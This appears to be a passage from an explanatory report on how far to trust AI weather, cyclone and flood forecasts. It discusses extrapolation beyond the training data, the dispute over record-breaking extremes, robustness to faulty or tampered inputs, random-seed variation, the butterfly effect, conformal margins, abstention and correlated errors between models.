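Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe for which they knew the right answers. The real error matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average inside the area of applicability, but was considerably larger outside it. In a similar simulation by Schumacher and colleagues, a model had a cross-validation error of 0.05. Its real error was 0.10 over the whole map and 0.044 within the area of applicability.

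A model's uncertainty estimate may give no such warning. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, and people often read the spread of those predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Meyer and Pebesma show that this spread can stay the same however far a case lies beyond the training data. The trees are all trained on the same cases, so their predictions can be similar and all wrong.

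The index depends only on the nearest training case, so one freak storm in the archive can make a new storm look familiar. Schumacher and colleagues therefore also count the training cases within the threshold distance. A storm with ten such neighbours and a storm with one would both pass the original test, but the prediction for the second depends on a single past event. In their simulations, predictions tended to be more accurate where there were more neighbours.

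The index also leaves out anything that isn't an input to the model, so the town's new levee wouldn't change it. It can understate a change in an input that hardly varied in the past, too. If the reservoir was half empty before every storm in the archive, its level would have had little effect on the predictions, so it would get little weight in the index. A full reservoir might then barely raise the index, although it would make a flood much more likely.

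The method works better for a model with twenty inputs than for a global weather model with millions. With that many inputs, nearly every new day differs from all past days in some combination of them, so a strict similarity test would reject almost every day. Weather researchers have instead used a cruder test that checks whether the temperature or wind at a place is more extreme than any in the training data.

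### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, applied this test to all land except Antarctica. For every quarter-degree square and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training period for most of the AI models they studied. They then looked for values beyond those limits in 2018 and 2020. In 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They counted each square and time separately, so a single heatwave could produce thousands of records.

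One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are deterministic. Over all days in 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind and, apart from Pangu-Weather, for temperature. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

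The AI forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. HRES tended to understate heat and wind records too, but by much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The AI models also predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones. The equations in a physics-based model don't cap how extreme a forecast can be, but Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

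### How averaging hides a record

Van Velthoven's group disputed this interpretation in October 2026, as did Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*. Both groups point out that deterministic AI models, which usually learn by minimizing squared error, predict the average of the possible outcomes.

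Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 44 °C, and the record is 42. The best forecast by squared error is 41, which is wrong by 3 degrees either way, for a squared error of 9. A forecast of 44 would be right half the time and wrong by 6 degrees the other half, for an average squared error of 18. A well-trained model therefore predicts 41, which is below the record, even though the chance of a new record is 50 per cent.

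An analyst who examines only the days when records fell will find that this model is always 3 degrees too cool. On the other days it is 3 degrees too warm, but the analyst has left those out. In general, let *μ* be the average of the possible outcomes given everything the forecaster knows, *Z* the outcome and *u* the threshold for a record. The average error on record days is

*μ* − E[*Z* | *Z* > *u*],

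where the second term is the average of the outcomes above the threshold. It is higher than *μ* whenever the outcome could also have fallen below the threshold, so the error is negative. Raising *u* can only make it more negative or leave it unchanged. Van Velthoven and colleagues conclude that errors growing with the margin don't prove that a model has a cap, because a perfect forecast of the average could show the same pattern.

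Selecting record days also creates the opposite problem, because a forecaster who predicted 44 every day would look perfect on those days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Averaging explains why the AI models understated records and predicted too few of them, but not why HRES had smaller errors on records. A single physics-based run, such as HRES, gives one possible future rather than an average. In the example, a run with no more information than the AI model would predict 38 or 44 at random. On days when the temperature reached 44, its average squared error would be 18, twice that of a constant prediction of 41. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, such as better information, a tendency to predict more extreme values, or reference data that favoured it in the scoring.

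Zhang and colleagues anticipated the problem of selecting events by their outcome. In one check, they used the cases where HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had both predicted a record, whether or not one followed. HRES again had smaller errors, which answers the objection for that pair of models. But the check covers far fewer cases and leaves out every day like the one in the example, when the average forecast stays below the record but the chance of breaking it is high. An ensemble is the right tool for such days, and Zhang and colleagues tested none.

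### Which dataset counts as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every quarter-degree square, so researchers have to score forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather. They can use ERA5 or the European Centre's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. In 2022 the centre produced the operational analysis with a newer model than ERA5's and at a finer resolution, about 9 km instead of 31. The two datasets often disagree about extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records over land in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

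Zhang and colleagues' main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. This is common practice, because each forecast tends to share the quirks of the data behind it. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2020 on a coarser grid, and scored every model against both datasets. These are the typical errors (root mean square) in forecasts two days ahead, in °C, for the heat records that appear in ERA5:

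| Forecast | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES ranks last in one column and first in the other, although the forecasts and days are the same. The ranking also reversed when Van Velthoven and colleagues, like Zhang's group, used only cases where both HRES and GraphCast had predicted a heat record. GraphCast's error was smaller than HRES's against ERA5 (1.07 °C compared with 1.31 °C) but larger against the operational analysis (1.09 °C compared with 0.90 °C).

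Zhang and colleagues also partly address this by scoring HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the operational analysis alone. HRES still did better on records. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on that analysis for 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. Any leakage would have helped GraphCast, so an unfamiliar dataset is unlikely to explain why it did worse. The weakness of these deterministic models on records looks real under the operational analysis, but the size of the gap with HRES, and for heat even its direction, depends on the dataset.

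### What the ensembles did

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and the newer WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They checked forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead, against the operational analysis. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded ERA5's 1979 to 2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day.

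For forecasts of records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24 per cent lower (better) than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21 per cent lower. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of record-breaking temperatures were hotter than any of the 50 physics-based runs forecast, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. During the July 2022 heatwave, every physics-based run was too cool for London even 12 hours ahead.

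Most weather services correct their ensembles statistically before using them, and a simple correction removed much of this weakness. It cut the share of records that exceeded every run to between 9 and 16 per cent, about as low as for the AI ensembles. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score improved by only 14 per cent.

Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. This is probably their most useful test for anyone issuing local warnings. The AI ensembles again did better than the physics-based ensemble, with Brier scores for records 7 to 19 per cent lower. But about half the station records were still hotter than every AI run, while 62 to 63 per cent were hotter than every physics-based run. A forecast for a square 25 km across can easily miss the hottest spot within it. When the researchers checked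 the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the operational AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and at some lead times the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records.

Some of these records may not have been new to the AI. The version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021, so a temperature that beat the 2017 record might not have beaten one from 2019 in the training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only temperatures beyond the ERA5 record for 1979 to 2021. They compared WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast with the physics-based ensemble on forecasts two to ten days ahead.

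Their main score covers every day, whether or not a record fell, and so avoids the forecaster's dilemma. It is

∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1(*x* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*, taken over all temperatures *z* above the record.

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be no higher than *z*, *x* is the actual temperature, and 1(*x* ≤ *z*) is 1 if *x* ≤ *z* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. In the earlier example, an ensemble that gives 38 and 44 equal chances scores 0.5 whichever occurs. A constant forecast of 41 scores 2 when the temperature reaches 44 and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 1. A constant forecast of 44 also averages 1, because its false alarms now count.

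Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles' scores for heat records were 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's two days ahead, but only 2 to 10 per cent better ten days ahead. The advantage grew with the severity of the heat. At two days, it was 55 to 62 per cent for heat at least two standard deviations above the old record, though only 28 cases in the sample were that extreme.

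These gains came largely from days without records. For WeatherNext 2, about 99 per cent of the improvement at the record threshold came from assigning lower probabilities to records that never happened. When heat records did fall, its forecasts were slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble's on a score covering the whole range of temperatures. A town that acts on low probabilities benefits from fewer false alarms, but they don't give it better warning of the heat that does arrive.

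The results for cold are more reassuring on that point. In the 203 cases where the cold was at least two standard deviations beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's average score two days ahead was 0.38, compared with 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble (lower is better). The other AI ensembles also outperformed it on the cold extremes that occurred. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict cap on what an AI model can predict.

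The results here also depended on which dataset the forecasts were scored against. Against the operational analysis, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble near the heat-record threshold, and better only well beyond it. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that part of the AI advantage when scored against ERA5 may exist because ERA5 also defines the records, which disadvantages a physics-based ensemble with a slightly different climate.

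The AI models did less well on wind. For wind records two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles scored 16 to 19 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble, but the small GenCast scored 29 per cent worse. Ten days ahead, for winds two standard deviations beyond the old record, only ArchesWeatherGen still scored better. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 21 per cent worse, and it gave such winds about five times the probability it should have. In the retest of the deterministic models, HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records whichever dataset was used as the truth. Zhang's result for wind has therefore held up better than the result for heat.

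A heat-warning office has good reason to prefer an ensemble to a single AI forecast, and some reason to prefer an AI ensemble to an uncorrected physics-based one. It should first test both at its own stations, correcting the physics-based ensemble as it would in use. An office that warns of windstorms has much less evidence for AI. Both October studies cover a single year, and the dispute isn't over. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke were testing AI ensembles and suspected they had similar limits.

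### Learning from weather elsewhere

A temperature that sets a local record may still appear elsewhere in a global model's training data. London first reached 40 °C in 2022, but the training data contain many such days in hotter places. The studies of records therefore can't show whether the AI models extrapolated beyond all their training data or applied what they had learned from Spain's weather to England.

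In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones (Category 3 and above) from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet, retrained it, and tested it on Category 5 storms. Its everyday forecasts were about as good as before, but it could not predict Category 5 storms from what it had learned about weaker ones. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong cyclones in other basins.

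The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 was unprecedented there, but GraphCast predicted it well. Citing a second paper by Sun's group, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that AI models may cope with weather that is new to a region if it behaves like past extremes elsewhere. One flood that researchers chose after it happened is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the cyclone experiment. A forecaster facing a local record should ask whether the training data includes similar weather of that strength from any region. If it doesn't, the experiment with no strong cyclones at all is the better guide. Zhang and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with extremes from physics-based simulations, which can produce many plausible storms that nobody has yet observed.

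Rarity alone doesn't determine where an AI model will fail. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI model Pangu-Weather with the European Centre's physics-based model on 104 typhoons from 2020 to 2024, grouped by the shape of their paths. Both models started from the centre's data. Pangu-Weather's track errors were 13.5 per cent smaller on average for the 83 ordinary typhoons and 9.4 per cent larger for the 14 that turned suddenly. But for the seven that looped, the rarest group, its errors were 32.9 per cent smaller.

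Xu and colleagues think that when the large-scale winds steering a storm are weak, its sudden turns depend on the fine structure of its core, and that AI models reproduce this structure poorly. The groups are small, and Pangu-Weather is now an old model. But an analyst who had only its average over all 104 storms would have missed the difference, and one who labelled every unusual path risky would have rejected the model's best forecasts.

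### Better tracks and weak winds

A newer study, *Can AI forecast the extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), compares AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. The cyclones come from every ocean, and the forecasts for each began about 12 hours before its first recorded wind speed.

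The evaluation scored each track forecast by how much probability it placed around the storm's true position, which is fairer than measuring the error of the average track. If half the runs take a storm to Florida and half to Mexico, the average track goes through the middle of the Gulf, where no run puts it. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, placed more probability near the true position than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90 per cent of the storms that could be scored. GenCast did so for 78 per cent. On a broader score for wind and pressure, both models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble was larger around cyclones than over the world as a whole. If the models performed well only in ordinary weather, one would expect their advantage to be smaller around cyclones.

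Both AI models still understated peak winds compared with the operational analysis, especially at shorter lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of it. The AI ensembles' stated uncertainty was also poorly calibrated. DeepMind had fine-tuned both models on the operational analysis, but their storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5, which are even weaker. The early training on ERA5 may therefore have a lasting influence, although the comparison can't prove it. DeepMind's separate hurricane model, which also learned from best-track records, predicts intensity much better.

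Chalumeau and colleagues also checked whether the predicted storms were physically coherent. In real cyclones, stronger winds go with lower central pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. The models reproduced this relationship even though they made both wind and pressure too mild. A forecaster may be able to correct a steady bias like this, but physically impossible combinations of wind and pressure would be much harder to fix.

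The study included only storms that became hurricanes, so it can't show how often the models predict hurricanes that never form. It also scored tracks only where enough of the runs contained the storm, which left 41 of the 53 storms from 2025.

### Places with few observations

Distribution shift also occurs between places. Field surveys and climate stations cluster in regions such as Europe, and maps that look complete can hide the gaps. Meyer and Pebesma give the example of a global map of soil nematodes, which are tiny worms. The map shows predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although there was no training data from either region.

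Checking whether a model is right is also harder in such places. Where stations are sparse, a reconstruction like ERA5 depends more on its physics-based model, so testing an AI forecast against it partly means testing one model against another. Wessel and colleagues found that ERA5 and the operational analysis differ on where in Africa heat records occurred. GenCast's temperature forecasts were worse than the physics-based ensemble's over parts of Central Africa, though better over most of the world's land.

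Flood forecasting has the same problem, because most rivers have no gauge to record their flow. An AI model can still make forecasts for them by learning from thousands of gauged rivers. Its inputs include the weather and features of each catchment (the land that drains into the river), such as area, slope and soil. It predicts the flow of an ungauged river from what it learned about similar catchments. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google tested a model of this kind, trained on data from 5,680 gauges, and reported the results in *Nature* in 2024. They found that it could predict floods on ungauged rivers five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system could estimate them for the same day.

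Developers can test such a model by hiding some gauges during training and treating those rivers as ungauged. If they hide one Alpine river but train on twenty others nearby, a good result is weak evidence that the model will forecast well for a river in the Sahel. A harder and more relevant test is to hide every gauge on a continent or in a climate zone and check the forecasts there.

A town on an ungauged river can then calculate the dissimilarity index for its own catchment. If few or no gauged catchments are similar, the model's published accuracy doesn't apply to the town, and the town shouldn't use a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of flooding in the cost-loss rule. The index may also fail to reflect a dam or diversion channel that isn't among the model's inputs, so the town should ask people who know the river. It can still respond to an alarming forecast by sending someone to watch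 the water, and it can install a simple gauge. One rainy season of readings would show whether the model predicts ordinary rises at the right time, but not whether it can predict a flood larger than any that season.

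## How the system behaves when its inputs or settings change

Robustness is the stability of a system's performance when its inputs, its conditions or arbitrary choices in its training change. For example, a flood model trained on hundreds of storms like the current one may still fail because a river gauge has jammed. No single score measures robustness, so a buyer has to decide what would count as a failure and then test the system by changing one thing at a time.

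### Missing and faulty inputs

The simplest test is to delete one input from past cases and rerun the model. Suppose a town's flood model misses 5 of 100 past floods when every gauge is working and 12 when the main upstream gauge is missing. The town then knows how much less to rely on the model when that gauge fails. If the model misses 5 either way, other inputs may be supplying the same information, or the model may never have used the gauge. The town can find out which by changing the gauge's reading and checking whether the forecast changes.

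It should also ask what the software puts in place of a missing reading, because a zero could also mean an empty river. *HealDA* (2026) describes an AI system that estimates the current state of the atmosphere from observations. The system fills gaps with zeros but adds a marker showing that no observation arrived. Even so, some of its largest errors in 2022 coincided with long gaps in data from microwave sounders, which are satellite instruments that measure temperature and moisture. A conventional system starts from its previous forecast, which carries older observations forward. HealDA uses only the latest batch, so a long outage reduces its accuracy more.

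*FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes tests of a similar system in which removing any single satellite instrument generally increased errors. A weather service can use such results to decide which instrument outages should make it cautious.

*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports a more reassuring test of an AI system that forecasts directly from observations. The developers withheld weather stations at random. Withholding 30 per cent of the stations hardly changed the errors, and withholding 50 per cent raised them modestly. But the developers left all the other inputs intact and measured errors against an analysis from their own project. Real outages also cluster. A hurricane that cuts the power along a coast disables neighbouring stations together, just where people most need the forecast, so testers should also remove every station in one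 region.

Faulty data can be worse than missing data because the output may look normal. Shen (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, started an NVIDIA weather model from completely random values. After a few steps, it produced smooth, coherent weather. A forecaster looking only at the output would have no reason to suspect the input, so a weather service has to check its data before the model runs.

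### Tampering

Some faulty readings may be deliberate. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the official temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, while the humidity fell sharply. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, gamblers had staked about $1.4 million on the city's highest temperature on those two days, and the French weather service complained to the police about suspected tampering.

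Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-risk company, had an automatic alert for sudden changes. He told a reporter that the temperature spike was an isolated jump at a single station (The Spokesman-Review, *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*). Comparing each station with its neighbours catches this kind of crude interference.

Subtler changes may pass that check. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) reports that altering 0.1 per cent of the measurements was enough to make an AI model forecast an extreme event that was not coming. Random noise is a poor test for such attacks because an attacker chooses the most harmful changes. A weather service can hire specialists to try to deceive its system, but their failure would show only that they could not do it with the time and access they had. If they succeed, forecasters need a quick way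 to check any surprising forecast against data the attacker could not have reached.

### Retraining with a different seed

A neural network starts training from random settings, and the computer usually shuffles the training cases. A number called the seed determines those settings and the order of the cases, so developers can change the seed, train again on the same data and get a different model.

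D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test cases from the same source as the training data. The test gives no reason to prefer one of these models over another, even though they may behave very differently in use.

They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of

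*β* − 1/*D*,

where *β* is the number of people each infected person infects per day and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. If *β* is 0.75 and *D* is 2, the rate is 0.25. If *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 20, it is also 0.25. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well, but at the peak the first has 6 per cent of the population infected at once and the second 53 per cent. More early case counts would not settle the matter. Doctors could settle it by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

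Neural networks have millions of settings that the training data may not fully determine. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's rank on the standard test was almost unrelated to its rank on the pixelated pictures.

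Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the ten had nearly identical probability calibration for the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration for a fifth type. The fifth type supplied only 287 test images, though the researchers checked that the small sample did not explain the wider variation in the models' ranking scores. A clinic that bought the fifth type of camera could get trustworthy or misleading probabilities depending on the random seed, an arbitrary number used in training.

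Distribution shift alone would not explain why identically trained models fail in different ways, because it would be expected to affect them all similarly. The problem also occurs in models that are not opaque. D'Amour and colleagues used British data to build 1,000 simple linear models that predicted eye pressure from genes. The models did about equally well on other British people, but how well each did on them hardly predicted how well it would do on people of other backgrounds.

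A weather or climate office can ask a developer for several versions of a model trained with different random seeds and compare them on the cases it cares about most. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports on two versions of an AI climate model, each trained with four seeds. All eight models stayed stable over 1,000 simulated years, and their simulated recent climates looked alike. But with longer training, the simulated climate drifted, and the seed affected when the drift began and how bad it became.

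If the versions behave alike, the data and design probably determine the behaviour, although all the versions could share a fault. If they differ, the office should test the exact version it will use, since good results from another version may not apply to it.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that variation between seeds also raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging system is better than another. If changing the seed moves a system's accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.4 points, two versions that differ only in their seed will be at least 0.5 points apart in over a third of comparisons (the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57). A vendor whose single model beats a rival's by 0.5 points may therefore just have had a lucky seed.

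### When stability is a fault

In most of these tests a smaller change in the output is better, but a weather model can be too stable. In the real atmosphere, tiny differences grow within hours in thunderstorms, spread to larger weather systems and make even the largest patterns unpredictable after about two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran six AI models five times each from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models the differences grew slowly, as if the weather were predictable indefinitely. In others they grew fast, but only because of numerical noise. For some models the result depended on the type of processor, so an office that moves an AI model to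 new hardware should rerun its past cases.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (August 2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues proposed that AI weather models are accurate and miss the butterfly effect for the same reason. The models' training data leave out small, fast processes such as individual clouds, so the models learn the average influence of these processes on large weather systems but not the rapid error growth they cause.

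The researchers tested this on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on data that varied in completeness. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the complete data showed something like it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

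Hassanzadeh and colleagues then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Small differences grew slowly in the 24-hour version, which gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. They grew much faster in the 1-hour version, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one with the simplified atmosphere, because the 1-hour version takes its own output as input 24 times as often as the 24-hour version, which could also degrade its forecasts. The researchers don't claim that the fast growth is the real butterfly effect. The 1-hour version also produced small-scale variation that its training data barely contain.

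AI models could also run backwards. A network trained on real weather to predict the previous day's state gave useful results 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Running a physics-based model's equations backwards fails almost at once because friction and mixing erase details the calculation would have to recover, but the network had learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

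An AI weather model that smooths out atmospheric detail can be more accurate on average but understate uncertainty. Suppose a forecasting office runs its model from 50 slightly different starting conditions, and every run puts next Thursday's temperature between 24 and 26 °C when the real possibilities range from 18 to 32 °C. The average may be an excellent forecast, but a farmer who took the narrow range as a sign of certainty would be badly misled.

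The practical harm today is probably smaller than this suggests. The weather estimates that forecasts now start from contain far larger errors than those in these experiments, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI and physics-based forecasts diverge similarly when their starting conditions differ greatly. Selz and Craig cite an earlier estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. The August paper does not establish how the missing effect changes probabilistic forecasts, especially those for several weeks ahead.

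Newer AI ensembles don't rely on small changes to the starting conditions to produce a range of forecasts, because their developers train them to produce a realistic one. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. The spread between the AI runs grew realistically for large weather systems, but the AI ensembles failed to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. In one of them, NeuralGCM, the spread at about 400 km began at less than a tenth of the European ensemble's and did not catch up. These results come from forecasts for a single date in June 2021.

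A user can test whether an ensemble's spread is realistic without deciding whether its physics is right. Over many forecasts, the typical distance of the runs from their average should roughly match the typical error of that average. If the runs usually lie within 50 km of their average track but that track is usually off by 100 km, the ensemble is overconfident.

### Searching for the change that matters

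Random changes can also miss a rare combination that would have a large effect. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for such combinations with NeuralGCM, which joins a physics-based core to learned components. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Nova Scotia in 2022, and searched for a similar starting state from which the storm would hit the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

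The computer calculated how the forecast pressure near where Sandy made landfall would respond to a small change in each starting value. It adjusted the values accordingly, reran the forecast and repeated this 1,000 times, with a penalty for moving far from the real starting state. With its starting values altered, Fiona turned sharply west and deepened to 919 hPa, compared with 940 for Sandy (lower pressure means a stronger storm). Four other ordinary hurricanes also became stronger than Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding winds rather than to the hurricane itself.

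When Hakim and Agrawal instead made 1,000 random changes of similar size to Fiona's starting state, none produced anything like this storm. An office that had run only the random test might have concluded that Fiona posed no threat to New Jersey. But the search doesn't estimate how likely the storm was, and the altered weather pattern was close to the coldest on record for the time of year. The search also used a model too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Finer versions of the model produced a similar storm, but nobody has yet checked it in a high-resolution physics-based model. An emergency planner could reasonably use the altered Fiona for an evacuation drill, but it would not be enough to justify ordering an evacuation.

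### How a system can signal its own doubt

Users also need to know how far to trust an ordinary forecast that might be wrong. A method called split conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the output of any model, however opaque. Suppose a town wants a margin around its river forecasts that contains the true level 90 per cent of the time:

1. It collects 99 past forecasts for cases that the model did not learn from.
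2. It records how far each forecast was from the true level, ignoring the direction.
3. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. It takes the 90th smallest, say 0.6 m, as the margin.
5. If the model now forecasts 3.1 m, the town reports 2.5 to 3.7 m.

The new forecast's error brings the total to 100. If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th in size, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 past errors. In general, with *n* past errors and a target of 90 per cent, the town uses the error at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the margin will be wide.

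The guarantee depends on past and new cases being exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. This is true of random draws from unchanging conditions but not of successive days of one flood. It also stops being true when conditions drift over time. If the town builds a levee and every error grows by half, the 0.6 m margin covers only the cases whose errors would previously have been below 0.4 m. If those were 75 per cent of cases, the margin now covers 75 per cent while the town still reports 90 per cent. The town can recalculate the margin from recent errors, but it needs at least nine of them to set a 90 per cent margin.

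Even without drift, the 90 per cent target is an average over all cases. If floods occur on one day in ten, a margin that contains the true level on 95 per cent of ordinary days but only 45 per cent of flood days still meets it. The town should therefore check the flood days separately.

The simple method also gives the same margin every day, so it can't identify the doubtful forecasts. With an ensemble, the town can vary the margin. It divides each past error by the ensemble's spread on that day, takes the 90th smallest ratio, say 1.8, and multiplies it by today's spread. A spread of 0.2 m gives a margin of 0.36 m, and a spread of 0.7 m gives a margin of 1.26 m, which may be too wide to be useful.

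The system can then abstain, meaning that it gives no forecast and passes the case to a person. Researchers call the share of cases a system answers its coverage, which is different from the share of true values that fall inside a margin. Answering fewer cases usually lowers the error rate. Suppose a system produces these results on 1,000 past cases when it answers only the ones it is most certain about:

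| Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| 800 | 32 | 4% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% |

A vendor could advertise the 4 per cent error rate and leave out the 200 cases that the system did not answer. The system would have got 48 of those cases wrong, or 24 per cent. If the town's forecasters get 15 per cent of the 200 wrong, abstention reduces total errors from 80 to 62. If they get 30 per cent wrong, the total rises to 92, and the town would have done better to let the system answer every case.

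Abstention works only if the system tends to abstain on the cases it would get wrong, which the town can check by comparing error rates in the answered and unanswered cases. The town also has to decide what happens if the system abstains in the middle of the night and nobody is free to take over, because residents may take silence for an all-clear.

### What agreement between systems proves

Another common way to judge a doubtful forecast is to check whether other systems agree with it. Agreement helps less if the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

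Correlated errors reduce the value of extra models just as they reduce the value of testing a model on extra towns in the same heatwave. Suppose five models each have a typical track error of 100 km and the correlation between any two models' errors is *ρ*. The typical error of their average is

100 km × √[(1 + 4*ρ*) / 5].

| Correlation | Error of the average | Equivalent number of independent models |
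|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 km | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 60 km | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 77 km | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 92 km | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the five models together are only slightly better than one, and even a thousand such models would have an average error of 89 km.

Models that rely on the same input can all fail at once. If five models issue yes-or-no flood warnings, and each independently misses 10 per cent of floods, all five will miss the same flood once in 100,000 floods. But if none of them can detect a flood without data from one satellite, and that satellite fails during 8 per cent of floods, all five will wrongly report no flood in at least 8 per cent of floods.

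AI weather models are likely to share errors, since most learn from ERA5 and many start from the European Centre's estimate of current conditions. The models that Selz and Craig tested differed greatly in size and design, yet all failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, and the researchers think the training data are the likely cause. Zhang's group found that AI models also tended to miss the same record-breaking weather. However, *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) found that accuracy depended mostly on which AI model the researchers used, while the way they varied its starting state mainly affected the early spread of the forecasts. An office with several AI models will probably learn more by running all of them than by running one many times from slightly different starting states.

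An office can estimate the correlation between the models' errors from their past forecasts of the same storms, counting errors to the east and west as opposites. A less accurate model may then turn out to be the more useful addition. Suppose the office's AI model has a typical error of 100 km. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate AI model reduces the error to 97 km if the correlation is 0.9. Averaging them with those of a physics-based model that has a typical error of 130 km, but a correlation of only 0.3, reduces it to 93 km.

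## Advice whose results cannot be checked in time

An engineer who sets the height of a sea wall for the 2080s will build only one, so even the eventual outcome will show little about whether the advice she followed was good. Suppose her model estimates a 1 per cent chance each year that the sea will overtop the wall. If the true chance is 2 per cent, the wall still has a 55 per cent chance of going 30 years without being overtopped, compared with 74 per cent if the model is right. Thirty years without overtopping would therefore favour the model's estimate over the higher one by odds of only about 4 to 3.

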